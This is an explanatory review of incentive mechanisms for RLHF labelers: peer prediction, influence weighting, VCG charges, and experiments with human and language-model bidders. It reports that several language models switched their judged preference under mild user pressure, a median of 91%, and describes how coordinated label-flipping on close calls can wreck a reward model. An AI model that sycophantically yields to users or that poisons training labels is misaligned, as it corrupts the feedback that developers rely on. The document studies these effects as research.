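| Always reports "first" | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every answer | −1 | 0.0900 |

The developer needs two halves because she sees only counts, not the underlying probabilities. If she squared the determinant from a single half, she would also pay for random variation in the counts. In the example, an honest labeler would average 0.34, and one who tossed coins would still average 0.25. Multiplying determinants from separate questions makes the contribution of chance average out to zero.

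If both labelers always report "first", they are still in equilibrium, because $\det V$ is zero and neither can earn anything by changing only her own reports. But they earn zero, whereas honesty would earn them 0.09. Kong proved that no combination of reporting rules pays any labeler more than she earns when everyone is honest. This largely answers the usual objection to peer prediction.

The last row of the table shows that a labeler who reverses every answer earns as much as an honest one, because her reports carry the same information. Her labels would train the model toward the answers she thinks are worse, and the payment does nothing to discourage this.

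The mechanism also pays nothing for knowledge that nobody else on the panel has. If a doctor is the only labeler who notices medical errors, her choices may be statistically unrelated to everyone else's. Her expected payment is then zero, although no other way of answering would earn her more than honesty does.

### Paying for the work of reading

A labeler who reads a fraction $e$ of the questions and fills in the rest without reading has $\det S=e$. If the other labeler does the same with a fraction $f$, each one's expected payment is proportional to $e^2f^2$. Suppose the developer multiplies payments by 100, and reading all four questions costs a labeler 4. If the other labeler reads everything, a labeler who also reads everything earns 9 and nets 5, while reading half nets 0.25 and reading nothing nets 0. If the other labeler reads only half, a labeler who reads everything earns 2.25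 and ends up 1.75 worse off than if she had read nothing.

The dominance result therefore covers what a labeler reports once she knows her preference, but not whether she makes the effort to learn it. Kong acknowledges that no mechanism of this kind can encourage effort when no other labeler makes any.

*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) found that the determinant payment may not be the cheapest way to get labelers to make an effort. The best scheme pays a fixed sum if the labelers' reports are informative enough about each other and nothing otherwise. Checking whether reports meet that threshold would take infinitely many questions, but Kong constructs a family of payments that need only finitely many, keep honesty dominant, and come as close to the threshold scheme as the developer likes.

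*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) applies this approach to RLHF. In its model, a labeler chooses how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully, and the assumptions about her choices match those that developers use to fit reward models. The paper defines three properties that a good mechanism should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, $\omega$-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. As the names indicate, these concern equilibria among uninformed labelers, truthfulness as a Bayes–Nash equilibrium (a weaker standard than DSIC) and effort. The researchers propose a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it has all three properties. The work is still a research proposal, with no established guarantee.

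### How "dominantly truthful" differs from DSIC

Kong calls a mechanism dominantly truthful if honesty maximises a labeler's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. Honesty must also pay strictly more than any other strategy except a consistent relabelling, such as reversing every answer, as long as at least one other labeler is honest and has preferences that are informative about hers. A flat wage is DSIC but fails this second condition.

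In other ways the property is weaker than DSIC, because the guarantee holds only on average, before a labeler knows how the others answered. Suppose labeler 2 reports first, second, first, second, and labeler 1 prefers second, first, first, second. If labeler 1 reports honestly, the determinants are −1 and 1, so she owes 1. If she had known labeler 2's reports, she could have copied them and earned 1.

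The average also depends on assumptions about the questions and how people answer them. Kong assumes that the questions are independent and that, in advance, the same joint probabilities apply to each one. Each labeler must also apply the same rule to every question, using only her preference on that question. Kong considers this reasonable if the developer shows each labeler the questions in a separate random order.

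In *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, Frongillo (2026) asked what happens if labelers see the whole batch before answering. A labeler might then adjust her reports to avoid choosing "first" every time. Frongillo proved that she can't gain from any such strategy as long as the others apply one rule per question, so honesty is still an equilibrium. In the example with four questions, she can expect a nonzero payment only if her true preferences differ within each half and her reports do too. If she then matches her reports to her preferences, each half's determinant averages 0.6. If she swaps them in one half, that half averages −0.6 and the product is negative.

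However, honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy. If labeler 2 ignores the answers and alternates between reporting "first" and "second", labeler 1 averages zero by reporting honestly but earns 1 every time by copying the pattern. Two labelers who agree on this pattern each earn 1 without reading the answers, which is 11 times what they earn by being honest in the example. Showing them the questions in separate random orders brings the average payment for this trick back to zero, unless they can recognise the questions.

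The labelers may not need to agree on anything in advance. Suppose both notice that choosing the longer answer takes no reading, and that the longer answer comes first half the time. If both choose it, their reports always match, and each earns 0.25 on average, nearly three times what they would earn by reporting honestly. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it considers only reports based on a labeler's honest preference. Kong mentions related work on people who coordinate on an easily checked feature, such as the first letter of the question.

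Forms that record less than the labeler knows, such as pairwise choices, can also undermine peer prediction. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies people who have finely graded judgements but may give only two answers. In this setting, several well-known peer prediction mechanisms lose most of the equilibria they have when people's judgements are as coarse as the form. According to Frongillo, the determinant mechanism is generally not truthful in this setting.

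Finally, Kong assumes that labelers care only about their payments. Suppose a labeler wants the model to flatter a certain politician, who comes up in one question in a hundred. If she always picks the flattering answer on those questions and is honest on the rest, she gives up about 2% of her expected payment, even if the developer can learn nothing about labeler 2's choices from hers on those questions. A modest interest in having the model flatter the politician could outweigh that loss.

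### The fewest questions that will do

Two papers from 2026 show that there is little room to improve on the determinant payment. They examine payments that average zero when two people's reports are unrelated and that make honesty the best reporting rule a person can apply question by question, whatever the joint probabilities. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) proved that with three or fewer shared questions, every such payment averages zero for everyone. With two possible answers, the determinant payment is the only one that works for four or five questions, apart from changes of scale, but others become possible with six.

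Kong's 2026 paper extends the lower limit to any number of answers $C$, showing that a payment whose average isn't always zero needs at least $2C$ questions. The average payment is a polynomial in the joint probabilities, and its degree can't exceed the number of questions. The polynomial must be zero whenever the determinant is zero, and it can't be negative anywhere, because a labeler could then do better by answering at random. Since it reaches zero without going negative, its slope there is also zero, so it must be divisible by the determinant squared, which has degree $2C$.

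Developers who want richer reports therefore need labelers to answer more of the same questions. Pairwise choices require four shared questions, while ratings from one to five require ten. Kong proved that if one labeler gives ratings from one to five and the other gives only a thumbs up or down, the first labeler's average payment must be zero, so the developer can't reward both.

Even with enough questions, the determinant can miss real information when there are three or more answers. Kong gives an example that fits a form with the options "first", "second" and "tie". When one labeler chooses "first", the other chooses "first" half the time, "second" a sixth of the time and "tie" a third of the time. When one chooses "second", the odds of "first" and "second" are swapped. When one chooses "tie", the other is equally likely to choose any of the three. The labelers' choices are clearly related,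 but the determinant is zero because the "tie" row of the matrix is the average of the other two rows. Both labelers therefore earn nothing on average for honest work.

Kong also proposes a payment based on the squared gaps between the joint probabilities of the reports and what those probabilities would be if the reports were unrelated. It needs only four questions for any number of possible answers, and it rewards every kind of dependence. But it deters only relabelling, answering without regard to one's preference, and mixtures of the two. In one example, a labeler with three possible answers can raise her expected payment by a third if she merges two of them.

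The noise is easier to reduce. The original payment depends on how the developer splits the questions into halves. Aznag and colleagues derived the version that doesn't, and proved that it has the lowest variance of any unbiased payment that uses the same fixed number of questions. With four questions, their version averages the payment over the three ways of splitting them in half, which cuts the variance by 40% in the example above. They also found a payment that needs fewer than three questions on average, but a particular batch may need many more.

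### Influence in place of payment

A developer who later learns which answers were better can reward accuracy directly, and the reward need not be money. In the mechanism of Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, labelers earn influence over later rounds of training. In each round, every labeler states the probability that the first answer of each pair is better. The developer averages these probabilities using each labeler's current weight, trains the model on the result by direct preference optimization and releases it. Customers' experience then shows which answer was really better. If $q$ is a labeler's stated probability and $p$ is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, her weight changes by the rule

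$$w\;\leftarrow\;w\,\big(1-\alpha\,(q-p)^2\big),$$

with the squared error averaged over all the pairs in the round. The constant $\alpha$ sets how harshly the developer treats errors.

Suppose a labeler believes that the first answer is better with probability $P$. Her expected squared error is then

$$(q-P)^2+P(1-P),$$

which is lowest when she reports $q=P$. If her belief is 0.7, an honest report has an expected error of 0.21, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Reading carefully also pays, as long as she values influence, because better-informed beliefs have lower errors.

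Hao and Duan describe the setting as a dynamic Bayesian game, but their definition of truthfulness is stronger than equilibrium because it requires honesty to maximise a labeler's expected total weight over all rounds, whatever the others report. Their mechanism meets this requirement because the others' reports don't enter the formula for her weight. The expectation is over her own beliefs about the outcomes, so honesty is dominant in expectation, as with the determinant payment. They define her utility as her weight alone.

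They measure performance by regret, the total squared error of the pooled reports minus that of the labeler who turns out to have been most accurate. In the worst case, plain averaging has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. With their rule and a suitable $\alpha$, the regret for $N$ labelers is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For example, suppose one of five labelers is always certain and right, and the other four are always certain and wrong. Plain averaging gives the right answer a probability of only 0.2, so the squared error is 0.64 in every round and the regret over 100 rounds is 64. With the weights, the accurate labeler has 92% of the influence after 30 rounds, and the regret over 100 rounds is about 6.7.

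The general bound is much looser than this. With five labelers and 100 rounds, it allows an average regret of 0.27 per round, while a developer who ignored the labelers and always put 0.5 on each answer would have an error of only 0.25. The bound falls to 0.027 after 10,000 rounds, which would take 192 years at the weekly pace Hao and Duan give as an example.

Hao and Duan's 2024 paper also reports that using the median does not make labelers truthful. The earlier result that the median is strategyproof assumed that labelers want the outcome to be close to their own opinions. In Hao and Duan's model, each labeler instead wants the developer to adopt their own report, so they all shift their reports toward the number they expect the others to give.

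In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) keep the same rule and compare it with other ways of setting weights. One common method infers the right answers from the reports, so labelers gain by siding with the majority, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Another, Hedge, shrinks weights exponentially with the squared error. This small change makes a labeler who leans toward an answer overstate her confidence. Hao and Duan also design a version that consults only one labeler per round and still keeps regret of order $\sqrt T$.

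The 2026 paper is more specific about where the outcomes come from, giving examples of questions whose factual answers become available later. Detectors in the pavement, for instance, record whether a road was congested. If the recorded outcome is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, a labeler's best report differs from her true belief by at most $\epsilon$, and the average regret per round rises by at most $2\epsilon$. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack this kind of verification.

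For matters of taste, the rule rewards labelers for giving the developer forecasts of what customers will like, rather than their own preferences. If a labeler strongly prefers an answer but expects only 40% of customers to prefer it, she maximises her weight by reporting 0.4. If customers fall for confident false answers, labelers gain influence by predicting that they will.

A labeler who wants influence presumably also wants to use it, and the model leaves this out. Her report in the last round can't affect any later weight, so in a process with 100 rounds, a labeler with a stake could report honestly for 99 to build up influence and then exaggerate in the last. Her power over the pooled report also depends on her share of the total weight, which the rule doesn't make her maximise. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and there is one other labeler, who has ten times her weight and is certain that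 the first answer is better. If she thinks the two answers are equally likely to be better, her expected share is highest when she reports about 0.48 instead of 0.5, because her weight affects her share more if the other labeler is wrong.

In the 2026 simulation with five artificial workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the influence after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were in use, using reports derived from radio receivers. These tests show that the weights give accurate sources more influence when the reports are honest, but no one in either test had the chance to lie.

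## First dispute: do labelers have the preferences and behaviour the theorem assumes?

The theorem behind externality charges assumes that each labeler cares how the model turns out, knows what she prefers, and submits whichever report serves her best. Each assumption can fail for real labelers. A labeler who doesn't care about the outcome gains by copying the others once the developer introduces a charge. A labeler with no settled preference has none to report honestly, and one who doesn't see that honesty is her best strategy may exaggerate.

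### Which labelers have a stake

Whether a labeler wants to steer the model depends partly on the job the developer gives her. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. A labeler can extend the designers' judgement by choosing as they would if they had time. She can supply evidence the designers lack, about facts or about what a community thinks. Or she can have authority, as a member of a group that represents the public and whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow.

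| Role | What she should report | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | What she believes is true | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community | What people like her think | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
| Authority | What she wants the model to do | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? |

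Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and treated less than 75% agreement with their own labels as a reason to reject an applicant. DSIC makes truthfully reporting her own preference a labeler's best strategy, but here that report is a mistake whenever her preference differs from the designers'. If she tries to steer the model, the designers can compare her labels with theirs and overrule her, so they have little need to charge her.

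A labeler who gives evidence about facts may also have a stake in the outcome if, for example, she works for the company that makes the medicine. But what she knows about the dose also affects how much the other labelers should value each answer, which violates the proof's assumption that nobody's valuation depends on what others know. Paying for informative answers is better suited to labelers who give evidence about facts.

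Labelers most plausibly have a stake when they have authority, because their role is meant to give them influence over the model. A representative sample of the public will include people who care a great deal about what a chatbot says about an election. The question can also make the stakes clear. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with questions that ask whether the system should be able to produce an output at all. Labelers who represent a community's views are in a similar position if they know what the developer will do with their answers.

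Coyne found all three roles in the research literature, but the examples of authority are research methods such as jury learning, which lets a developer decide which groups' judgements count and in what proportions. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and a 2022 paper by the AI developer Anthropic fall under extension and evidence. Authority, the role in which DSIC matters most, may therefore be the least common in commercial training so far. The need for DSIC is clearer when organisations share a fine-tuned model, like the hospitals in Sun and colleagues' example, because they have to use it.

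Developers don't always tell labelers which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions called for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs without specifying whose standard to use. Coyne argues that labelers then answer different questions. One may report company policy, another her own view and a third her guess about public opinion. All three can be truthful, but no payment rule will make their reports comparable.

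### How often labelers try to steer

There is little direct evidence that labelers misreport to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that labelers may manipulate how reports are pooled to serve their own beliefs and goals, but they support this with proofs and constructed cases. Sun and colleagues programmed the lies in their experiments. Park and colleagues' comparison with online ratings is only an analogy, and ratings are hard to interpret because a person who leaves one star may be trying to pull down the average or may have hated the product.

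The same ambiguity makes strategic labeling hard to observe, so the lack of recorded cases doesn't show that it is rare.

The charge tempts labelers who have no stake in the outcome to copy the average. If most labelers are like this, the charge could cause more false reports than it prevents.

### Labelers who contradict themselves

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have documented people answering questions on which they have no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labelers often do the same in RLHF. They searched two existing datasets for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

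Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. Forty-four of the 136 involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, and that in another 14 the person had made one up on the spot.

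PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that it treats as the same request in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Rewording that request lowered the average rating from 80 to 65.

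This study's best-known result is that leaving out inconsistent people changes whether a panel judges some prompts harmful. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much the person's ratings varied within the theme. They divided this by how much the person's ratings varied across random groups of prompts of the same size. People below the median on this ratio, the more consistent half, gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent people flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

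That published figure may be too high, because it seems to add two counts together. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of whether someone has a preference, because it compares ratings of different prompts. Suppose one person rates five prompts about self-harm at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because she thinks some are much worse than others, while another rates all five at 100. Both might give the same ratings a month later, but the first looks far less consistent by this measure. Since the scale stops at 100, strict raters' scores tend to bunch at the top. This could explain part of the negative correlation (−0.65) between people's inconsistency and their average harm rating.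 A developer who filtered by this ratio might remove lenient people rather than people without opinions. Most people's ratios were also below 1, so their ratings were more consistent than chance would produce.

The repeated and reworded items are better evidence, and they show a limit of DSIC. The inequality takes a labeler's preference $\theta_i$ as given and covers only whether she reports it. Suppose the other two members of a panel of three report 0.2, and a labeler's opinion is 0.6 on Monday and 0.2 on Tuesday. Under Park and colleagues' charge with squared gaps, she reports honestly on both days. If the developer asks on Monday, she pays 0.036 and the pooled opinion is 0.333; on Tuesday, she pays nothing and the pooled opinion is 0.2.

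If such changes are random and independent, they mostly average out over a large panel, but the effects of wording don't. If a reworded question lowers everyone's opinion by 0.15, the pooled opinion also falls by 0.15. The charges stay the same, because they depend only on how far each labeler's opinion is from the others'. Whoever writes the question can move the result without anyone lying or paying more.

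Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they treat a choice that someone makes 75% of the time as a weak but real preference. The harder cases are contested questions of value, where labelers are also most likely to have a stake.

### Labelers who don't notice a switch

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After ten of the comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one of the two answers. In six cases, this was the answer they had picked. In the other four, it was the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

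In 91% of the 200 switches, the participant explained the choice without mentioning that anything was wrong. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants didn't flag any of their four switches. Some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Wu's figure is close to the 87% in the original experiment, which switched photographs of faces.

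The 91% may include switches that people noticed but didn't object to. About 40% of participants showed some awareness, and nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never objected during the task. Others wrote explanations that matched their original choice. A paid worker who suspects a website error may carry on without mentioning it.

This result suggests that asking labelers to justify their answers is a poor way to check them, and that many of these preferences were weak. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because the switch came after the choice, when an ordinary system would already have recorded the label.

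DSIC makes honest reporting a labeler's best strategy, but an honest report of a weak preference is of little use. A labeler who doesn't notice that someone has reversed her choice is also unlikely to be using it to steer the model. Strategic misreporting is a more realistic worry on the few questions where she has strong views.

Those few reports could still matter. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels. Reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points for the smaller of two models, so a developer might not notice. Reversing labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. Labelers who coordinated on close calls could therefore do a lot of damage to a reward model.

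### Whether people find the dominant strategy

Even a labeler with a stake and a clear preference still has to recognise that honesty serves her best, or at least behave as if she did. The second-price auction is a good test of whether people do this, because it is the simplest VCG mechanism and economists have run it in laboratories for decades. Each participant receives a private value for an imaginary item and earns real money according to how well they do.

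Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that people tended to bid above their values. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects figures from later experiments. In Kagel and Levin's 1993 study, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were at it and 6% were below. In an experiment Shengwu Li published in 2017, about half of the play followed the dominant strategy and about 40% of bids were too high.

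Clarke's charge for public goods is closer to labeling, since in both cases everyone gets the same outcome. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac tested it in the laboratory in 2000 and found that most people misreported their values.

Higher stakes don't necessarily make people report honestly. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites research on the system that matches US medical graduates with hospitals. Applicants are advised to rank honestly, and a bad match can affect their careers, yet a noticeable share submit rankings that don't fit their preferences.

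Overbidding may persist because it rarely has visible consequences. Suppose three bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 49, and one with a value of 30 bids 33. If the other two are honest, her extra 3 changes the outcome only when the higher of their bids is between 30 and 33, which happens about 8% of the time. Overbidding costs her an average of 0.12 per auction. Otherwise, she loses anyway or wins at the price she would have paid with an honest bid, and she may conclude that bidding high helped.

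Labelers would have even less to learn from. Suppose a panel has 100 labelers, and each one's loss is the squared gap between her true opinion and the pooled opinion. Exaggerating by 0.4 then leaves a labeler worse off by only 0.0016 overall. She can work this out only if she knows what the pooled opinion and her charge would have been had she reported honestly.

Explaining the incentives can make matters worse. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied the binarized scoring rule, a common way to reward people for stating honest probabilities. A person states how likely an event is and can win a fixed prize. Her chance of winning is 1 minus the squared gap between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her overall chance of winning is highest when she states the probability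 she believes.

People who received information about the incentives were less truthful than people who didn't, and truth-telling was most common when the researchers withheld the numbers. When people chose directly from the available incentives, most didn't pick the option that is best in theory. Danz and colleagues' working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported error rates above 40% when the incentives were transparent, with only 15% of participants consistently telling the truth.

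The false reports tended toward 50%. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says so, her chance of winning the prize is 91% if the event happens and 51% if it doesn't, for an average of 79%. If she says 50%, her chance is 75% either way. That lowers her average chance by four percentage points, but it may look safer than risking 51%. Danz and colleagues attribute the errors to a biased perception of the incentives.

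This rule elicits beliefs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to VCG payments. But Park and colleagues' charge with squared gaps has a similarly flat maximum, and it is harder to understand because it also depends on what everyone else reports. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed many such experiments and concluded that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs have incentives that discourage truthful reports.

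### Simpler formats, practice and advice

Li responded to the auction results with a stricter standard called obvious strategyproofness. Under this standard, the worst outcome a participant could get by staying honest must be at least as good as the best outcome she could get by lying, judged from the first point where honesty and the lie lead to different actions. She then doesn't need to think through what the others might do.

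A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. If a painting is worth 10 to a bidder, an honest bid of 10 may lose and leave her with nothing, while a bid of 11 may win at a very low price. To see that bidding 11 is a mistake, she has to compare what the two bids would get her for each possible rival bid.

An ascending clock auction gives the same result in a simpler way. The price rises steadily, and each bidder decides whether to stay in or leave. A bidder who values the item at 10 gets nothing if she leaves before the price reaches 10, and she can't do worse by staying until then. Once the price passes 10, staying can lose her money but can't gain her any.

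People play this version better. Shah and colleagues used published statistics to reconstruct the average error as a share of the average value. It was 9.3% with sealed bids, 5.8% with a clock that hid when rivals left, and 3.5% with a clock that showed it. A 2022 study by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that even describing a sealed-bid auction as a clock made bids more truthful.

The pooled-opinion form isn't obviously strategyproof, because a labeler can't see that honesty is best by comparing its worst case with the best case of a false report. Suppose a labeler in a panel of three holds the opinion 0.6. If she reports it honestly, her loss and charge total 0.24 in the worst case, when both others report 0. If she reports 0.7, they total only 0.003 in the best case, when the others average 0.6. Honesty is still better against any given pair of reports from the others.

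A series of simple questions might help, as the clock does, but it won't always be possible to design one. Zhu and colleagues note that a standard strategyproof method of matching students to schools has no obviously strategyproof version for some ways of ranking the students. But obvious strategyproofness may be a stricter standard than necessary. Few people would need an explanation before voting honestly in a majority vote between two styles, yet that vote fails the standard when everyone votes at once, because a person who votes for the style she dislikes may still see her favourite win.

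Practice is another possible remedy, and labelers who answer thousands of questions get plenty of it, but they learn little from it unless they see the effects of their mistakes. A developer could show each labeler what a different report would have cost her, though this would also reveal much about how the others had answered.

The easiest remedy is to tell labelers that honesty is their best strategy and leave out the formula. Danz and colleagues' results suggest that this might work better than a full explanation. DSIC has an advantage over other standards here, because it makes the advice true whatever the other labelers do. Under the minimum rule, a labeler who checked the advice would find it false.

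However, this defence changes what the payments are for. Labelers who follow the advice are honest because they trust the developer, and they might have been just as honest for a flat wage. The charge matters for the few who study the rule for ways to exploit it, who are also the people most likely to understand it.

### Language models as bidders and judges

Some developers now use language models instead of human labelers. Coyne describes systems in which a model ranks the answers, sometimes by applying written principles that people chose. If models supply the reports, it matters whether they follow a dominant strategy.

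Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two of Meta's models in a VCG auction for one item. The highest-value bidder was told the item was worth 90; the next-highest value was 65. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The highest-value bidder still won every time, because even a bid of 75 was above 65. If the developer were averaging reports instead, each error would have changed the result.

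Shah and colleagues compared five models with people in second-price auctions. The table gives the average error as a share of the average value, and whether bids that missed the value by more than 2% were above or below it.

| Bidder | Average error | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | Only one error |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | All too low |
| People (reconstructed) | 5.6% | Mostly too high |
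| GPT-4o | 8.7% | Mostly too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | Mostly too high |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | Mostly too low |

Zhu and colleagues tried to improve the bids of four older models without changing the auction. With values between \$0 and \$49, the models' bids were off by \$3.20 on average. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, reduced the error to \$1.95. Explaining what happens when they win and when they lose reduced it to \$1.29. Both effects were only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for having tried 20 changes. Asking the models to think about their rivals' bids made their own bids worse, as did telling them to be averse to risk.

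Newer models did much better. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 did too under the usual description, but it missed by \$8.70 on average when the researchers described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. In many of these cases, it correctly worked out the best strategy for a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. The same rewording didn't affect GPT-5. None of these studies tested the strongest models available by the end of 2026, which may be less sensitive to wording.

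In all three studies, the prompt gave the model a value for the item and a goal. The tests therefore measure whether a model follows a dominant strategy, not whether it has a stable preference of its own.

Wu tested stability by asking fifteen models to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then calmly telling them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But when the user correctly recalled the model's choice and pressed it by saying that the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. A DSIC mechanism that collected the model's report after such a remark would record the user's preference instead of the model's original one.

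## Second dispute: can the costs be collected, and do they withstand collusion?

Labelers expect wages, and few would take a job if they could be billed for it. A company that wanted to charge them for externalities would therefore have to deduct the charge from their pay, as Park and colleagues suggest. Charges are easier to collect from organisations that buy a shared model, like the hospitals Sun and colleagues describe, because they already expect to pay.

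### Wages and deductions

A fixed wage doesn't affect a labeler's incentives, because it is part of the term $h_i$ in the Groves formula. The same is true of a wage that depends only on other people's reports, such as a bonus for joining a panel whose other members disagree.

Adding a payment that depends on a labeler's own report, such as a bonus for agreement, to an externality charge usually breaks the guarantee. In the earlier panel, labeler 1 values style A at 5, and labelers 2 and 3 value style B at 2 each. If she reports truthfully, A wins and she is left with 1 after a charge of 4. If the developer also pays a bonus of 2 for siding with the majority, she does better by claiming to prefer B, because she then collects the bonus and owes nothing.

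A developer also can't deduct more than a labeler's wage, and minimum-wage laws may lower that limit. If the developer waives the part of a cost that exceeds the wage, labelers have a new reason to lie. Suppose labeler 1's wage is 3 and A is worth 3.5 to her. An honest report gets her B and her full wage, for a total of 3. If she reports 5, she gets A and owes 4, but the developer can take only her wage of 3, so she ends up with 3.5.

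The remedy is to set the wage at least as high as the most a labeler can be charged. In a choice between two styles, nobody owes more than she claimed her favourite was worth, so if claims are capped at 10, a wage of 10 is enough. Under Park and colleagues' charge with squared gaps, a labeler on a panel of $N$ owes at most $(N-1)/N^2$ per question, or 0.0099 when $N$ is 100. If labelers value a squared gap of 1 at \$10, each owes at most 10 cents per question, or about \$50 for 500 questions, which an ordinary wage could cover.

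Charges may also change who accepts the job. The VCG mechanism ensures that an honest labeler does no worse than if she had stayed silent, but only when the value she places on changing the model is counted. A labeler who doesn't care how the model behaves just loses money. People with unusual views can expect the largest deductions, so if everyone earns the same wage, they have the most reason to decline, and the panel becomes less representative. The developer can't refund the difference, because the refund would depend on the labeler's report. The developer could pay more to people from a region or profession whose views are often unusual, as long as nobody can fake membership.

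### Charging for influence or for dissent

The usual reply to the objection that people who disagree with the majority unfairly pay the most is that the charge depends on a labeler's influence over the result, not on her view. This reply works when the developer chooses between two styles. Suppose three labelers value style B at 2 each and two value style A at 2.5 each. B wins by 6 to 5. If any one of the three were absent, A would win by 5 to 4, so each of them pays 1. The two in the minority pay nothing because neither changed the result.

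The reply is weaker when the developer averages opinions, because the labeler furthest from the others always moves the average most. The reply also doesn't help a poor labeler, who may give up influence that a rich one would pay for.

Ausubel and Milgrom also mention the complaint that people can pay different prices for the same thing. In their example, two bidders each bid 12 for one of two identical items and each win one, but one pays 8 and the other pays 1 because they bid differently for the pair. Labelers on different panels would have a similar grievance. A labeler who reports an opinion of 0.6 is charged nothing if the other panel members average 0.6, but is charged for the same opinion and the same work on a panel with a different average.

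### Where the money goes

If the developer keeps the money, she gains by inflating the charges. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) describes how an auctioneer can do this in a second-price auction. If the top bids are \$15 and \$10, a fake bid of \$14 makes the winner pay \$14 instead of \$10. A developer could similarly invent a labeler who values B at 0.9. A would still win, but labeler 1 would owe 4.9 instead of 4 and couldn't tell that the added labeler was fake.

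Returning the money to the labelers would remove this temptation, but each refund must depend only on other people's reports. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) cites a theorem by Green and Laffont that such refunds cannot, in general, balance the budget exactly.

An example with two labelers shows why. Labeler 1 values style A at 1 or 3, and labeler 2 values style B at 2 or 4. Each pays $h_i$ minus the value the other gets from the chosen style, so the payments always sum to zero only if $h_1+h_2$ always equals the total value of that style. When labeler 1's value rises from 1 to 3, the total rises by 1 if labeler 2's value is 2, and doesn't change if it is 4. But only $h_2$ depends on labeler 1's report, and it can't depend on labeler 2's, so $h_1+h_2$ must change by the same amount in both cases and can't always match the total.

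The developer can still return part of the money. Cavallo (2006), in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, proposed calculating, for each of the $n$ participants, the smallest total that could have been collected with any report from her, given everyone else's reports. She receives $1/n$ of that minimum, which her own report can't affect.

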